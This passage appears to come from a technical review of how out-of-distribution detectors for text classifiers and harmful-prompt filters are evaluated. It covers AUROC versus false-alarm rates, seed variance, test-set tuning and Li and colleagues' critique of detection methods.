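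An oracle classifier, trained on labelled ID and OOD examples, tests whether there is any usable difference between them. It measures the difference in length if given only word counts, and the difference in vocabulary if given a bag of words, though the HuffPost oracle showed that a weak classifier can understate the vocabulary difference. If given embeddings, it measures the difference that the encoder has preserved. Running all three would show what kind of difference a dataset pair contains, which a single label such as "near" can't do.

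*Trust The Typical* (T3) uses quantities that measure how much new texts overlap with ID texts. It draws a ball around the embedding of each ID text, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest ID neighbour. One of the quantities, *precision*, is the share of new texts that fall inside at least one ball. If 30% of the OOD texts lie where ID texts never occur, precision approaches 70% as the ID sample grows. An average distance could hide this mixture of overlapping and distant texts.

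*Coverage* also responds when two datasets occupy the same region in different proportions. It uses balls around the new texts, each reaching the $k$-th nearest new text, and counts the balls that contain at least one ID text. For large samples, the expected share in a given region is

$$
1-e^{-\lambda k r}
$$

where $r$ is the density of ID text divided by the density of OOD text, and $\lambda$ is the number of ID texts per OOD text. With equal numbers of texts and $k=5$, coverage is 99% where the two kinds are equally common and 39% where OOD text is ten times as common.

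### A good AUROC with an unusable threshold

*Trust The Typical* also tested KNN distance on text embeddings. The last column shows the share of safe prompts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the harmful texts. The paper calls this FPR95, but it reverses the usual definition.

| Toxicity dataset | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 0.837 | 80.6% |
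| HASOC | 0.831 | 82.4% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.804 | 83.0% |
| OffensEval | 0.803 | 90.0% |
| CivilComments | 0.800 | 87.9% |
| Davidson | 0.772 | 94.3% |

An AUROC of 0.80 may sound respectable, but a chatbot with this filter would refuse most of its ordinary users. Part of the problem is arithmetic. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the share of ID texts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts is

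$$
\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.95)-\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)
$$

If the scores of safe and harmful texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of harmful texts also wrongly flags 68% of safe ones at an AUROC of 0.80, 43% at 0.90, 25% at 0.95 and 5% at 0.99. KNN does worse than these figures imply, so its scores must depart from such curves. Some harmful texts probably lie so close to safe ones that catching 95% requires an extremely strict threshold.

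How well a detector works in practice also depends on how rare OOD text is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and resemble those in HatEval. The KNN filter catches 95 of them but also flags about 7,980 safe prompts. The better of T3's two versions on this dataset flags 4.1% of safe prompts, or about 400, but four out of five prompts it flags are still safe.

Measuring false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts can mislead in the other direction. By this measure, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flags 100% of safe prompts on all six datasets. It normally outputs a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, so its scores take only a few values. If it marks fewer than 95% of the harmful texts as unsafe, only a threshold that flags everything can catch 95%. When *Trust The Typical* used the probability that the model assigns to "safe" as the score,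 the false alarm rate fell to between 49% and 83%. For a classifier that gives only verdicts, it is more useful to report how many harmful and how many safe texts it flags in normal use.

An operator would learn more from a test that starts with the false-alarm rate they can accept. The tester sets the threshold to give that rate on ID texts kept out of the test set, then reports the share of OOD texts caught and the actual false-alarm rate on the test set. The threshold is an estimate. With 1,000 ID texts and a target of 5%, only 50 texts lie beyond it, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%.

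### The same classifier trained eight times

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, fine-tuned BERT on three classes of AG News and used the fourth, "Sci/Tech", as OOD data. They did this eight times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Detection changed a great deal between runs, even though accuracy on the three ID classes hardly changed (mean 97.5%, standard deviation 0.1 points).

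| Score | Mean AUROC | Best run minus worst run | Place among seven scores | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN distance | 0.792 | 0.148 | 1st to 5th | 71.7% |
| Local outlier factor (cosine) | 0.781 | 0.112 | 1st to 5th | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.781 | 0.083 | 1st to 7th | 71.9% |
| Energy | 0.725 | 0.232 | 1st to 7th | 82.1% |
| MSP | 0.711 | 0.357 | 1st to 7th | 83.2% |

Szyc and colleagues conclude that a researcher could put the methods in almost any order by picking a seed. That is nearly true for AUROC, but the average places in their supplement show a stable pattern for FPR95. The average places of the four scores computed from embeddings add up to the lowest possible total, so, barring ties, these scores took the top four places in all eight runs. MSP's FPR95 also differed by only five percentage points between its best and worst runs. So the seed mostly changed how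 MSP ranked the texts BERT was confident about, and had less effect on which texts fell below the FPR95 threshold.

They suggest that training fixes the boundaries between classes but constrains the overall arrangement of embeddings much less, and that detectors which model this arrangement are affected most. This fits their image tests, in which KNN's AUROC on one pair of datasets varied by 50 points between seeds and MSP's by three. But with BERT on AG News, MSP varied more than any distance-based score, so their explanation may be right for image networks but doesn't account for the BERT result.

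Measuring how much AUROC varies between training runs requires repeated training, not more OOD texts. In the image tests, drawing a different sample of 10,000 OOD images moved AUROC by at most 1.5 points, because all the samples went through the same trained network. Detecting a small difference between detectors takes many runs. If AUROC has a standard deviation of five points between runs, two detectors that differ by two points and use separately trained classifiers need about 50 runs each before the difference is twice its standard error. Running both detectors on the same classifiers takes fewer runs, because any variation they share cancels out.

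### Learning from the OOD texts in the test

A threshold, setting or method chosen with the test's own OOD data will look better than it is. Li and colleagues measured how large this effect can be for Mahalanobis distance on images. They kept only the main directions in which the embeddings of ID and OOD images vary, and chose the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC on the test. This raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the directions that suited one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. A detector tuned this way would therefore lose its reported improvement on a different kind of input.

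Choosing a detector's settings by their scores on the test data raises the reported score even when no setting is better than the others. If ten settings are equally good and their measured AUROCs differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will exceed the true value by about three points on average. To avoid this, a tester can choose settings on one OOD dataset and report results on another of a different kind, or use no OOD text until all settings are fixed.

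The F1 scores for OR-Bench in *Trust The Typical* show how choosing a threshold on the test data can make a useless detector look good. One method had an AUROC of 0.417, worse than chance, but an F1 of 0.833. The test contained 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, so labeling every prompt safe would also give an F1 of 0.833, with safe prompts as the positives. *Trust The Typical* reports each method's F1 at its best threshold, which for this method apparently accepted every prompt.

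OOD data can affect a T3 score in a less obvious way, because two of T3's four quantities, coverage and a related one called recall, use balls whose size depends on the other texts in the test. When many harmful posts from one dataset are scored together, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and may contain no safe text. A single harmful prompt among ordinary requests would have a larger ball and might look more normal. Without these two quantities, T3 flagged 21% to 35% of safe prompts on four benchmarks, while the full version flagged less than 2%. *Trust The Typical* attributes the improvement to the different kinds of deviation that the four quantities detect. Some of it may instead come from which texts are scored together. A tester could check this by adding harmful prompts one at a time to a large batch of safe ones.

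### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues think the detection methods themselves are flawed, not only the tests. They call detection with a classifier trained only on ID data "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which ID label to choose, and feature distance measures whether an input's embedding is unusual. Neither measures the probability that the input comes from another distribution, and Li and colleagues show cases in which the scores don't match that probability.

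In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. It could tell cats from vehicles without features that distinguish cats from dogs, so its embeddings of cats and dogs almost coincided. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence also fails for ID inputs. An image with several familiar objects has several correct labels, so the classifier is rightly unsure about it. Uncertainty scores separated such images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

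Extra training data doesn't solve this. Some methods estimate the uncertainty caused by limited training data, which should be high for unfamiliar inputs. But this uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data is added, even though the added data contains no new kinds of input. In a test with three image classes, detection got worse as Li and colleagues added more in-distribution data.

Their direct evidence from text is thin. It consists of the BART classifier trained on MNLI, whose confidence failed to separate SNLI from MNLI. SNLI has the same three labels and differs mainly in source, so BART may well have classified many of its pairs correctly. QNLI is a better test, because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI's labels don't fit that task. There the scores accepted between 82.6% and 88.4% of the pairs. (The main text of the paper puts the figure for QNLI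 above 92%, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

The argument about confidence carries over to text almost unchanged, as RoBERTa's confident errors on withheld banking intents show.

The argument about features applies less well to text. The network in the dog experiment had learned only the features needed to distinguish three classes, whereas a language model has been trained on text about nearly every subject before it is fine-tuned. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on material similar to the OOD data reduces the problem. Such pre-training was a special case among their image models but is normal for text classifiers.

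A distance may fail to use the relevant information in an embedding. On the withheld HuffPost classes, Mahalanobis distance was near chance with pre-trained RoBERTa, while KNN distance did much better with the same embeddings. Fine-tuning on the ID labels improved both, although the training data contained no OOD text. ID labels can thus help identify useful directions in the embedding when the new classes differ from the old ones in the same way that the old ones differ from each other.

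The best reply to Li and colleagues is that every detector, including their own alternative, needs a choice about which differences matter. Nobody can compute the ratio of OOD to ID probability they ask for without assuming something about the OOD distribution, and they acknowledge that the user decides what counts as OOD. In their example, the ID data contains 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. An accurate model of the individual breeds can make any dog look about 100 times as unusual as any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals. The choice is implicit in confidence and distance scores, and a tester can find out whether it suits a particular use.

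The likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and a pre-trained language model makes its assumption about OOD text explicit. It worked almost perfectly on distant datasets but much less well on withheld AG News classes. This suggests that a rough assumption is good enough for far-domain shift. It is less adequate for same-domain shift, because the detector has to pick out the small differences that matter and the ID data may not show them.
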